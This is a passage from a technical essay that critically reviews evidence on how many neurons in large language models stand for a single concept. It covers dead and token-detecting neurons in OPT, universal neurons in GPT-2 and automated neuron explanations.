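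"Neurons in Large Language Models: Dead, N-gram, Positional" explains this difference between early and later layers by the number of concepts relative to the number of neurons. Early layers deal mostly with shallow patterns such as particular words, which are few enough that a large model can give many of them a neuron each and have neurons left over. Later layers deal with finer distinctions of meaning, which far outnumber the neurons.

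If neurons were plentiful, it would be odd for some early-layer neurons in Pythia to respond to many unrelated word sequences, as they do. Dead neurons could also result from how ReLU affects training. ReLU is flat below zero, so a neuron that never fires gets no training signal through its own weights and tends to stay inactive, whether or not the model could have used it.

Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, watched this happen in a six-layer model with 32,768 neurons per layer. They counted the neurons that fired at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens:

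| Layer | Fired in the first training batch | Fired in a batch at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0% | 13.3% |
| 2 | 93.2% | 79.3% |
| 3 | 90.9% | 71.0% |
| 4 | 89.0% | 73.0% |
| 5 | 88.2% | 86.1% |
| 6 | 87.5% | 95.6% |

At step 50,000 of a million-step training run, Wild and Anderson permanently switched off every neuron that had been silent in a single batch of 8,192 tokens, about 30% of the total. They found no statistical difference in accuracy over the rest of training. When they switched off the same number at random, performance collapsed. A batch that size is far too small to establish that a neuron is dead, but the result shows that most of the silent neurons were doing little or nothing for the model, though average accuracy could miss a very rare use.

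They then trained a new model in which each layer had only as many neurons as it had used in an earlier run. If the first layer had left neurons unused because it had no more concepts to represent, it should have used nearly all of its neurons in the new model. It used 18% of them, compared with 23% in the earlier run, and the new model performed substantially worse. The share of neurons in use also depended on the learning rate (the size of the training steps), ranging from 13% to 37% in the first layer across four settings. Because this share varies so much with a training setting, I think the dead neurons in OPT are weak evidence that its early layers had more neurons than they needed for their concepts.

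### Neurons for a handful of tokens

To find token detectors, Voita and colleagues applied three steps to the live neurons in the lower half of each model:

1. Keep the neurons for which one to five tokens account for at least 95% of firings.
2. Of those tokens, keep the ones that make the neuron fire at least 95% of the time they appear.
3. Accept the neuron if the remaining tokens still account for at least 95% of its firings.

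To pass, a neuron must have a precision and a recall of at least 0.95 on ordinary text, counting even its weakest firings. The test excludes only firings on the marker that begins each text, which make up most of the firings of many neurons. By comparison, Anthropic's raters wanted one rule to cover 80% of the strongest firings.

The tokens in a group are usually variants of one word. One neuron detects "title", "titles" and "Title", and another detects "he", "him" and "himself", capitalized or not. No layer of the largest model covers more than about 1,500 tokens, but all the layers together cover over 10,000, roughly a fifth of the vocabulary. Each layer mostly covers tokens that earlier layers don't.

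Larger models have more token detectors. In the smaller models, the number of detectors rises and then falls with depth, while models with 13 billion parameters or more have many from the first layer.

The test is weaker for neurons that seldom fire. Voita and colleagues don't describe a minimum number of firings, so a neuron that fired only three times in 5 million tokens, on three rare tokens that each appeared once, would pass. By the rule of three, we need about 60 firings without an exception to be confident that fewer than 5% of a neuron's firings have some other cause.

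This matters much more for their test of three-token sequences, which allows up to 50 sequences per neuron and otherwise works the same way. Many three-token sequences appear only once in a sample of this size, so a neuron that fired on just 50 of these, all unrelated, would meet every condition. The researchers found more of these detectors in larger models, and the number of sequences covered rose sharply at 30 billion parameters, but we can't infer from this how many of the neurons stand for one thing.

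### Removing the word that set them off

A neuron's output weights can be compared with the vector for each token in the vocabulary, which shows roughly which next tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. Earlier work had concentrated on the tokens that a neuron promotes. Voita and colleagues also looked at those it suppresses:

| Detected tokens | Some promoted tokens | Some suppressed tokens |
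|---|---|---|
| title, titles, Title | holder, holders, sponsor | title, titles |
| weather, Weather | patterns, conditions | weather, Weather |
| school, schools, schooling | girl, boy, district | school, schools |

Token detectors promote plausible continuations, such as "patterns" after "weather", and suppress the tokens that made them fire. For over 80% of these neurons, the output points away from the triggering tokens, whereas a random direction would do so about half the time.

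The residual stream at each position starts out representing the current token and must end up representing a prediction of the next one. Voita and colleagues conclude that the model explicitly removes information about the current token, instead of only burying it gradually under later additions. They believe theirs was the first example of a mechanism specialised for removing information from the stream. Their evidence comes from the weights, so a more direct test would be to ablate the detectors and check whether the current token could still be identified from later layers.

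### Neurons that track position

Some neurons fired only at the first few positions of a text, whatever it said. This led the researchers to look for neurons that respond to position, using mutual information, which measures how much knowing the position tells you about whether the neuron fires. If f is the share of all tokens on which the neuron fires, fₚ is its share at position p, and T is the number of positions (2,048 here), then

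I = (1/T) Σₚ [fₚ log(fₚ/f) + (1 − fₚ) log((1 − fₚ)/(1 − f))]

With natural logarithms, a neuron that always fires in the first half of a text and never in the second scores 0.69. One that fires on 60% of tokens in the first half and 40% in the second scores 0.02. Voita and colleagues called a neuron positional if it scored above 0.05.

The cut-off excludes some neurons whose firing depends entirely on position. A neuron that always fires at the first ten positions and never afterwards scores only 0.03, because it is silent at so many positions that there is little uncertainty about whether it will fire. The test could therefore miss some of the neurons that prompted the search.

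In models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters, the most common positional neurons switch on and off repeatedly along the text. Ten such neurons in the second layer of the smallest model have staggered ranges that together cover every position. Larger models have none of these, and their positional neurons follow looser patterns, such as firing less often after a certain point. A small model that the researchers trained without explicit position information still developed positional neurons, but none that switch on and off repeatedly.

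Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-2 and found similar neurons, concentrated in layers 0 to 2. A neuron that fires exactly at positions 300 to 600 has a simple description, but it describes a token's position rather than a property of the text, such as being in French. A human rater looking at snippets would probably see unrelated passages and call the neuron polysemantic. Whether it counts as standing for a single concept depends on the definition of "concept".

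### What share of the model this is

The largest OPT model that Voita and colleagues studied has 64 layers, and *μ-MoE* (2025) lists its MLP width as 36,864, which makes 2,359,296 neurons. The share of token detectors depends on which of these go into the denominator. The paper gives the 70% dead share only for some layers, so the rows for live neurons below apply it to the whole first half as a rough upper case:

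| Denominator | Neurons | Share that are token detectors |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP neurons | 2,359,296 | 0.23% |
| All live neurons | about 1,534,000 | 0.35% |
| First half of the model | 1,179,648 | 0.45% |
| Live neurons in the first half | about 354,000 | 1.5% |

The same 5,351 neurons make up between 0.23% and 1.5%, depending on which neurons are included in the total. The 0.23% figure is the right one for how much of the network these neurons account for, while 1.5% is a better guide to what a working early-layer neuron is likely to do.

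Some detectors may not stand for a single concept. The rule allows a detector to respond to five unrelated tokens, though most groups are variants of one word. A neuron for "school" presumably also fires on "a school of fish", so, as with "bank", it responds to one word with more than one meaning.

The omissions are probably larger. A neuron that detected days of the week would fail the test because it would respond to at least seven tokens, and a neuron that detected French perfectly would fail for the same reason. The 0.23% therefore covers only one narrow kind of single-concept neuron, and the total could be many times higher.

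### Models without exact zeros

Most newer models don't use plain ReLU. *Prox*, a 2026 paper on making MLPs cheaper to run, names SwiGLU as the most widely used gated design, found in Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral. Each neuron has two sets of input weights, g and u, and its activation is

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + exp(−z))

SiLU is almost never exactly zero, so negative inputs don't silence a neuron completely. *ReLU² Wins* (2024) makes the same point about non-ReLU models in general. As with GELU, a researcher has to choose a threshold, and the choice matters because a small SiLU output can still produce a large activation. If g · x is −1, SiLU gives −0.27, but if u · x is 10, the activation is −2.7.

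Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, found a neuron in OLMo-7B whose slightly negative SiLU values seem to matter. When "again" is a plausible next word, such a value leads the neuron to reinforce that prediction. The neuron's strong positive activations often come just before "meanwhile" or "instead", and its strong negative activations have no obvious connection with "again". A count of single-concept neurons in gated models would have to examine both positive and negative activations, since a neuron could have a different meaning for each.

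Gerstner and Schütze also question whether the removal of current tokens extends to other models. In 12 gated models, the typical neuron in the early-middle layers writes something similar to what it detects, and this tendency reverses only towards the last layers. OPT's token detectors are in the first half of the model and mostly remove the token they detect. Both results can be true because a group as small as 0.45% of a layer's neurons would barely affect the layer's average.

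A gated model has activations of exactly zero if its gate uses ReLU. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained such models with a penalty that pushes activations towards zero, and found that over 99% of activations could be zero with negligible harm to performance. This figure doesn't show how many neurons never fire, because a neuron that is zero on 99% of tokens still fires on the rest. The penalty also makes the figure a poor guide to ordinary gated models.

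There is better evidence for token detectors outside OPT. GPT-2, which uses GELU, also has neurons that respond to a single word or part of a word, mostly in its first two layers.

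## Neurons that recur across training seeds in GPT-2

The evidence for single-word neurons in GPT-2 comes from *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. Gurnee and colleagues looked for meaningful neurons without first choosing concepts to test. They compared copies of GPT-2 that differed only in the random seed, which determines a model's initial weights, and searched for neurons that fire on the same text in every copy. They called these neurons universal and found that they made up about 1.3% of the neurons in the larger of their two GPT-2 models.

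Gurnee et al. hypothesised that universal neurons, those that recur across training seeds, were more likely than others to be monosemantic, so counting them might give a rough estimate of how many neurons are independently meaningful. This is plausible because a feature useful enough to get its own neuron should get one whatever the starting weights. The features that share a polysemantic neuron probably end up together partly by chance, so a different seed should combine them differently.

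### Matching neurons between models

Gurnee and colleagues ran 100 million tokens of varied text through five copies each of GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160M, trained from different random seeds. For every neuron in one copy of a model, they calculated the Pearson correlation between its activations and those of every neuron in the other four copies. GPT-2 medium has 98,304 MLP neurons, so comparing two copies involves about 9.7 billion pairs of neurons.

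A neuron can have a high correlation without having a real counterpart. If all the neurons in a layer tend to fire more on common words, for example, almost any mixture of them will correlate with a neuron that does the same. The researchers therefore multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix, which approximately rotates them, and looked for the best match among the resulting mixtures. The excess correlation of neuron i is

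ϱᵢ = (1/4) Σₘ (maxⱼ rᵢⱼ − maxⱼ r̄ᵢⱼ)

where the sum runs over the four other models, rᵢⱼ is the correlation with neuron j of model m, and r̄ᵢⱼ is the correlation with mixture j. Here is the calculation for an invented neuron:

| Other model | Best correlation with a neuron | Best correlation with a mixture |
|---|---|---|
| b | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| c | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| d | 0.86 | 0.24 |
| e | 0.74 | 0.20 |
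| Mean | 0.80 | 0.21 |

The excess correlation is 0.80 − 0.21, or 0.59.

Rotating the other model's layer removes a one-to-one match between neurons. Suppose a neuron has an exact twin in that layer, which has 4,096 neurons that vary equally and independently. A random mixture of the layer's neurons typically correlates with the twin at 1/√4096, or 0.016, and the best of 4,096 mixtures reaches about 0.06. The neuron correlates with its twin at 1, so the excess correlation would be about 0.94.

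Because the formula averages the correlations, a neuron can pass even if one model has no close counterpart. For example, correlations of 0.9 in three models and 0.2 in the fourth average 0.725, which is 0.515 above the baseline in the table. But this seems uncommon, because the highest and lowest of the four correlations differed by only 0.105 on average for neurons with an excess above 0.5.

### How the count depends on the threshold

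Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5:

| Model | MLP neurons | Universal neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 98,304 | 1,253 | 1.27% |
| GPT-2 small | 36,864 | about 1,530 | 4.16% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | about 460 | 1.26% |

(The paper prints 1.23% for GPT-2 medium, but 1,253 divided by 98,304 is 1.27%.)

They say plainly that there is no principled threshold for universality, and a later study shows how much this matters. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied three thresholds to five seeds of GPT-2 small at three points in training:

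| Training steps | Excess correlation above 0.6 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.00% | 4.74% | 9.58% |
| 200,000 | 2.35% | 5.56% | 10.99% |
| 300,000 | 2.41% | 5.71% | 11.33% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 multiplies the share by almost five.

Nandan and colleagues' figure of 5.71% is higher than the earlier 4.16% for the same kind of model, probably in part because they judged each pair of models separately and then averaged the shares. A neuron with excess correlations of 0.6, 0.55, 0.4 and 0.35 has a mean of 0.475, so it fails the original test, which requires a mean above 0.5, but it counts as universal in two of the four comparisons. Other neurons pass the original test but fail some of the comparisons. These have less effect on the average because more neurons lie just below 0.5 than just above it. Nandan and colleagues also used only 5 million tokens,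 which makes the correlations of rarely firing neurons less reliable.

GPT-2 small has more universal neurons than GPT-2 medium, even in absolute numbers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universality may decline as models grow. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M has the same number of layers and neurons as GPT-2 small but less than a third of its share of universal neurons. These two models differ in their training text, in how they encode position and in whether they used dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training). Three models are too few to separate the effects of these factors from the effect of size. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten seeds of Pythia at each of five sizes, so someone could now measure the effect of size within one family.

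### Rare and strong activations

Besides having large weights and large negative offsets, universal neurons fire less often than others in the same layer. The numbers that enter their activation function also have high skew and kurtosis. For values x with mean μ and standard deviation s, these are

skew = mean of ((x − μ)/s)³

kurtosis = mean of ((x − μ)/s)⁴

Skew is positive when the extreme values lie mostly above the mean. Kurtosis is high when a few extreme values account for much of the variation. A bell curve has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3, and most non-universal neurons were close to both. The values of universal neurons were usually below zero and occasionally far above it.

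Gurnee and colleagues point out that a monosemantic neuron should look like this, because it stays silent until its feature appears. But skew and kurtosis mostly measure how rarely a neuron fires. Take an idealised neuron that is either on or off, and is on for a share p of tokens. Its skew is (1 − 2p)/√(p(1 − p)) and its kurtosis is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3:

| Tokens on which the neuron fires | Skew | Kurtosis |
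|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 1% | 9.8 | 98 |
| 0.01% | 100 | about 10,000 |

These statistics can miss neurons for common concepts, because a perfect detector of a concept present on 20% of tokens has almost the same kurtosis as a normal distribution. They also can't rule out that a neuron responds to many rare phrases, as some neurons in Pythia's early layers do. For a neuron that fires on 1% of tokens, the statistics have the same values whether those tokens represent one concept or a thousand.

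### Families of universal neurons

To find out what the universal neurons respond to, the researchers inspected many of them by hand and then wrote several hundred automated tests. Each test labels every token by some property, such as containing a digit, and measures how much of the variance in a neuron's activations the label accounts for:

1 − ((1 − β)V₀ + βV₁)/V

Here β is the share of tokens with the property, V₁ and V₀ are the variances of the neuron's activations on tokens with and without it, and V is the variance over all tokens. The result equals the square of the Pearson correlation between the activations and the label, so a neuron with a correlation of 0.9 scores 0.81 and one with 0.5 scores 0.25.

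These are the main families, apart from neurons that track position like those in OPT:

| Family | What makes the neurons fire | Where they are |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token | one word or part of a word | mostly the first two layers |
| Alphabet (a subclass of single-token) | one letter, and more weakly tokens that begin with it | no separate figure |
| Previous-token | a property of the token before, such as containing a comma | most often layers 4–6 |
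| Syntax | negation, plurals, verb forms | throughout the model |
| Semantic | topics and kinds of text, such as places in Canada or medical abstracts | no figure |

Single-token neurons were the most common. Some distinguish between uses that the tokens alone don't. For example, the letters "an" can be a word or appear at the start or in the middle of a longer word, and neurons for the same letters can respond differently in each case. Gurnee and colleagues think the model uses these neurons to extend its embedding, the table that gives each token its initial vector.

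Eighteen of the 26 letters have alphabet neurons with an excess correlation above 0.5. The researchers discovered previous-token neurons when they noticed one that seemed to depend only on whether the preceding token contained a comma. They then reran the single-token tests with every label shifted forward by one position and found many more.

Semantic neurons are the hardest to test automatically. The researchers used the source of each passage and hand-labelled topics, and acknowledge that this misses many interpretable neurons. They found neurons for places in Japan and in Latin America, and many that respond to non-English text. These resemble the context neurons in Pythia.

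The families support the hypothesis that universal neurons tend to have recognisable meanings. But Gurnee and colleagues report only that the neurons "usually have clear interpretations", without giving the share of the 1,253 that fit a family. They also don't describe running the same tests on a sample of the other 97,051 neurons, so we can't tell how much more often universal neurons have a clear meaning than ordinary ones do.

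### Neurons that promote or suppress a set of tokens

In later layers, many universal neurons are easier to understand from their effect on the next token. As with OPT's token detectors, comparing a neuron's output weights with the vocabulary gives each token a score that is positive if the neuron promotes it.

Gurnee and colleagues sort neurons by the distribution of these numbers. A prediction neuron strongly promotes a small set of tokens and has little effect on most others, so the distribution has high kurtosis and positive skew. A suppression neuron lowers the scores of a small set, which gives high kurtosis and negative skew. A partition neuron promotes one large part of the vocabulary and suppresses the rest, for example separating tokens that begin with a space from those that don't. In GPT-2 medium, one prediction neuron promotes whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly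 years, and one suppression neuron suppresses tokens that contain an opening bracket. Almost all the universal neurons in later layers are one of these three types.

Suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token is one they suppress. For example, a neuron that makes years less likely fires mainly just before years. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it fires when a year is plausible but not certain, and that several prediction and suppression neurons together give a better-calibrated estimate than any one alone.

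Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) tested part of this idea on the ending "-ing" in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They trained probes on 32 prediction and suppression neurons to tell whether the next token would be "-ing". Every probe that used one neuron did worse than the probes that combined several. A neuron can thus have a clear effect on one ending while the model relies on a group of neurons to predict it.

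Prediction neurons become common after about the middle of GPT-2 medium, and suppression neurons abruptly outnumber them at the very end. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern in all five seeds and, with small differences, in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Lad and colleagues studied 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families and found that prediction neurons were most common at about 85% of the model's depth. Gerstner and Schütze found that both types tend to be in the last layers of OLMo-7B. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) studied models that run some of their layers repeatedly. In most of them, these neurons were mainly in the final layers, which run only once, but Ouro also had some in its repeated layers.

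Prediction and suppression neurons are much more common in some model families than in others. In Microsoft's Phi models, Lad and colleagues found that nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer were prediction neurons and 25% were suppression neurons, presumably in the layers where each was most common. This was five to eight times the density in GPT-2. If a focused effect on the output were enough to make a neuron monosemantic, the monosemantic share in some layers would be far higher than the 1.3% of neurons that recur across seeds.

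Some neurons have a clear function without standing for any concept. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium with unusually large weights but almost no direct effect on the relative scores of tokens. When they raised its activation, the final LayerNorm shrank everything else in the residual stream, which evened out the scores. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Halving the scores makes them 51%, 31% and 19%, so the model is less confident but the order stays the same. The researchers think the neuron may regulate the model's confidence, though in some cases raising its activation had the opposite effect. Someone reading the text that activates it most would probably find no common topic.

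### Vocabulary kurtosis as a sign of a single meaning

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, go further and treat high kurtosis over the vocabulary as a sign that a neuron is monosemantic. As evidence, they use neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that Hong and colleagues had identified as each strongly promoting one concept. The median of these neurons had higher vocabulary kurtosis than 90% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B.

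This difference is real, but it doesn't make kurtosis a good detector. If 100 of 10,000 neurons are concept neurons of this kind, half of them (50) have a kurtosis above the Llama median, but so do about 950 other neurons. Only 5% of the neurons above that value are therefore known concept neurons. Some of the other 950 may also stand for one concept, but their kurtosis doesn't show which. The comparison is also slightly circular, because Hong and colleagues' neurons stand out for their strong effect on a few tokens, which is what kurtosis measures.

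Nor does kurtosis depend on whether the promoted tokens are related. In a vocabulary of 50,000, a neuron that promotes 50 tokens equally and ignores the rest has a kurtosis of about 1,000. If it promotes ten unrelated groups of 50, the figure is still 98, compared with 3 for a bell curve. (Avrahamy and colleagues subtract 3, so a bell curve has a kurtosis of 0 in their paper.)

They use kurtosis mainly to take neurons apart, with a method called ROTATE. It starts from one of a neuron's weight vectors, w, and searches for a vector v of the same length that minimises

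−λ log(1 + K(v)) + 1 − cos(v, w)

where K(v) is the vocabulary kurtosis of v in their version, cos(v, w) is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and λ sets the balance. The first term favours vectors that affect only a few tokens. The second keeps v close to the original neuron. After each search, the method hides the tokens that v affects most and starts again, so that the next search finds something else. It repeats this 50 times and never needs to run text through the model. The researchers call the resulting vectors vocabulary channels.

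To test whether channels describe real behaviour, they applied the method to 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. A language model wrote a description of each channel, then 40 examples that matched it and 40 that didn't. In Llama, the neuron fired significantly more strongly on the matching examples for 71% of channels in one layer and 58% in the other. In Gemma, the figures were 46% and 47%. The random baseline was between 17% and 25%.

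The researchers also removed single channels from a neuron's weights. The neuron's activation fell towards zero on the examples they had assigned to the removed channel and hardly changed on the others. This result follows partly from the arithmetic, because they had assigned each example to the channel it matched most closely. Removing a channel v of length 1 lowers w · x by (w · v)(v · x), and v · x is large for the examples assigned to v.

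ROTATE finds separate channels for the positive and negative activations of one neuron in Gemma. The neuron activates positively on technical text about negation and opposites, and negatively on phrases about delay, such as "it wasn't until 1817". The tokens it promotes also change with the sign. So this neuron has at least two functions, and a reader who looked only at its largest positive activations would miss the second.

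But Avrahamy and colleagues chose 50 channels per neuron in advance, so the number of channels doesn't measure how many meanings a neuron has. Hiding tokens after each search can also split one concept across channels. For example, a neuron for music might yield one channel for jazz and another for opera. The method can also find only features that line up with the vocabulary, so it would miss neurons that track position or regulate confidence.

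Vocabulary kurtosis seems to reflect something models learn. In OLMo-2-7B, the median was near zero before training (a bell curve has a value of 0) and rose sharply early in training. By the end, it was highest in the middle and final layers. Prediction and suppression neurons fit this pattern better than single-token detectors, which are mostly in early layers.

### Persistence during training and the effect of ablation

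Nandan and colleagues also followed universal neurons through training and found that over 80% of those universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The figure was above 90% in the last two of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, while the middle layers were less stable. The total share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% to 5.56% between the first two checkpoints, at 100,000 and 200,000 steps, so up to a third of the universal neurons at the second checkpoint became universal after the first.

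Nandan and colleagues conclude that universal neurons emerge early. Their first checkpoint is a quarter of the way through training, so the study can't show when or how most of these neurons formed. In Pythia, many neurons that distinguished German from English started and stopped doing so much earlier in training. The persistence rate also depends on the threshold, because a neuron whose excess correlation falls from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as lost.

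Zeroing all the universal neurons at once changed the model's predictions substantially, while zeroing non-universal neurons had little effect. The researchers write that they removed all non-universal neurons, but that would be more than 94% of the model's MLP neurons, and it is hard to believe that a model could lose so many with hardly any damage. Elsewhere they call the non-universal neurons control neurons, so they may have used a smaller sample. If the two groups were the same size, the result would mean that universal neurons matter more on average.

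Removing universal neurons from the first layer did by far the most damage. This makes sense if many of them are single-token neurons that extend the embedding, because every later layer depends on their output. The damage doesn't show that each neuron stands for one concept, since removing a neuron with many important uses would also do a lot of damage.

### Extra meanings in shared neurons

A neuron can have a close counterpart in other models and still respond to unrelated things. Suppose two neurons in different models both fire on the same 1% of tokens, and each also fires on another 0.5% that the other ignores. If each neuron is either on or off, their correlation is

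(0.01 − 0.015²) / (0.015 × 0.985) = 0.66

With a baseline of 0.10, the excess correlation is 0.56, high enough for the neurons to count as universal even though a third of each neuron's firings are unrelated to the shared feature. If the unrelated firings were on 0.1% of tokens, the correlation would be 0.91, almost a perfect match. Extra meanings that activate the neurons only weakly would reduce the correlation even less.

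The near-duplicates that Gurnee and colleagues found within single models suggest that this may really happen. Several universal neurons often fired on the same token, and 105 responded to the marker at the beginning of a text. It seems wasteful for a model to use several neurons for one feature when a single neuron with larger output weights could do the job. The researchers considered five explanations:

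- The training method penalises large weights, so it pays to spread the work over several neurons.
- Dropout encourages redundancy.
- Some of the neurons are left over from earlier in training.
- The neurons agree on common features but respond to different rare ones.
- Each neuron makes its own errors, and the average of several is more reliable.

When they compared the neurons' weights, they found very few true duplicates, which they took as evidence for the last two explanations. If the neurons differ on rare features, many universal neurons are polysemantic, though this would barely affect correlations over ordinary text. But if they only make different errors, they could all be monosemantic. The weights don't show which explanation is right. Under either one, there are more universal neurons than distinct concepts they represent.

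### Single-concept neurons found in only one seed

The count can also miss neurons that stand for a single concept, because two seeds may divide the same subject differently. In the earlier example of capitalised text, suppose one seed has the three narrow neurons, for abbreviations (50% of capitalised tokens), constants (30%) and shouting (20%), while the other four seeds each have one neuron for all capitals. If capitals are rare, each narrow neuron's correlation with the broad one is about the square root of its share, or 0.71, 0.55 and 0.45. With a baseline of 0.10, only the abbreviation neuron would pass the threshold, although each of the three stands for a single concept.

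Models trained from different seeds may also have neurons for different rare concepts. Recognising the most useful features helps every model, but there may be many more moderately useful features than available neurons. Suppose there were 100,000 equally useful concepts, and each model had neurons for a random 10,000 of them. A given concept would then have a 10% chance of having a neuron in any other model. For a neuron to have an average excess above 0.5, it would need an exact counterpart in at least three of the other four models, if its best correlation in the rest was no better than the baseline. The probability of that is 4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 + 0.1⁴, or 0.37%, so only about 37 of the 10,000 monosemantic neurons would count as universal. Real concepts aren't equally useful, so the overlap should be larger than this, by an unknown amount.

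Image networks provide some evidence for both problems. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of an image classifier from different seeds and matched their units by correlation. In the first layer, the best matches had correlations close to 1 and the worst about 0.3. Some features in one network had no matching unit in another. They also suggested that networks may use different numbers of units for the same subject. If one network had six units for faces and another had five, one of the six would have no partner.

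## Automated explanations of every neuron, from GPT-2 XL to Llama 3.1

Matching neurons across seeds shows which ones recur, but not what makes each one fire. At two minutes per neuron, one person would need about five years of full-time work to examine all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, instead had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each neuron, then scored how well the explanation predicted the neuron's activations. Over 1,000 explanations, or about 0.33%, scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

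### Explaining, simulating and scoring

The researchers ran text through GPT-2 XL and recorded each neuron's activation on every token. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), which reused OpenAI's code, describes using 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each. For each neuron, the researchers gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the strongest activations, as a list of tokens with their activations on a scale from 0 to 10, and GPT-4 wrote an explanation.

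GPT-4 then acted as a simulator. It used the explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token of some new text, without access to the real activations. The simulated activation is an average of the possible answers from 0 to 10, weighted by the probability GPT-4 gives each. If it gives 70% to 10, 20% to 8 and 10% to 4, the simulated activation is 9.

The explanation score is the Pearson correlation between the simulated and real activations. Here is an invented example with five tokens and two competing explanations:

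| Token | Real activation | Simulated from "weather" | Simulated from "the seaside" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| rain | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| hit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| coast | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| **Score** | | **0.96** | **0.25** |

For "weather", both columns have a mean of 3. The products of the deviations from the mean add up to 59, and the squared deviations add up to 68 for the real activations and 56 for the simulated ones. The score is 59 / √(68 × 56), or 0.96.

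A second kind of score tests whether the explanation captures what the neuron does for the model. The researchers replace the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measure how far the model's predictions move. They compare this with the effect of replacing every activation with the neuron's average:

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. If the simulated activations move the predictions by 0.02 and the average moves them by 0.05, the score is 0.6. According to *Automated Interpretability*, class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), this score took too much computation to use widely, and the researchers relied on the correlation after finding it a reasonable proxy.

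### How the scores are distributed

Most explanations were poor. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which later built on the method, reports that the average score was 0.151 and that the most common scores in most layers were close to zero.

Three other publications report figures for the high end of the score distribution. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, counted about 1,700 explanations that scored at least 0.8. Lee and colleagues found that the 1,000 best scores ranged from 0.83 to 0.98. Atkinson and Feucht report that a score of 0.718 is higher than that of roughly 98.5% of neurons, which I take to mean neurons in the whole model.

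| Score of at least | Neurons | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | about 4,600 | 1.5% |
| 0.80 | about 1,700 | 0.55% |
| 0.83 | about 1,000 | 0.33% |

So the 0.33% that follows from "over 1,000" is a little low, and 0.55% is a better figure for a threshold of 0.8. The threshold is arbitrary, and lowering it from 0.80 to 0.72 nearly triples the count.

In its summary of the study, OpenAI says that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. The 1,000 best-explained neurons were mostly in the first few layers, especially the second. GPT-2's single-token neurons are also concentrated in its first two layers, so many of the best-explained neurons may simply detect a word. Lee and colleagues show one from the first layer that responds to words about shops and retail.

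Scores fell with depth, and they fell steeply in larger models. OpenAI suggests that the two trends may be connected, because later layers are harder to explain. The neurons in larger models may represent subtler things, as Elhage and colleagues also suspected of their 64-layer model, while the explainer and simulator stayed the same. The lower scores therefore don't show that single-concept neurons are rarer in larger models.

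The scores also depend on the text used to compute them. Most neurons fire rarely, so a random sample may contain no firings for the simulator to predict. If a neuron fires on one token in 10,000, five random excerpts of 64 tokens have a 3% chance of containing any firings. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, which combine random excerpts with some of those where the neuron fires most strongly. These scores were higher than those on random text alone. According to Huang and colleagues, the published scores come from ten excerpts per neuron, five of each kind.

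### What a low score can mean

A low score might mean that the neuron has several meanings. The best evidence for this is an experiment in which the researchers searched for explainable directions in layer 10. They started with a random mixture of neurons, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the mixture to fit the simulated activations better, and repeated the process. The resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, while the average neuron in that layer scored 0.147. GPT-4 could therefore explain and simulate some directions in this layer much better than it could the typical neuron. But the procedure searched for the directions GPT-4 could explain most easily, so neurons with a single meaning might not all have scored as well.

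The explainer may also miss a meaning that the neuron has. OpenAI found that more capable explainers got higher scores, that people still wrote better explanations than GPT-4, and that GPT-4 improved its explanations when it revised them after considering possible counterexamples. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, Lee and colleagues raised the average score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125 by changing only the prompt, replacing OpenAI's format with the plain text followed by a list of the tokens with the strongest activations. With GPT-4, all five formats they tried scored between 0.119 and 0.124.

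Some neurons have a single function that a short explanation of the text can't capture. OpenAI mentions concepts that people have no words for. Neurons that track position are a simpler case. The excerpts were only 64 tokens long, so a neuron that fires only at positions 300 to 600 would never have fired on them. The GPT-2 neuron that may regulate the model's confidence is probably another case.

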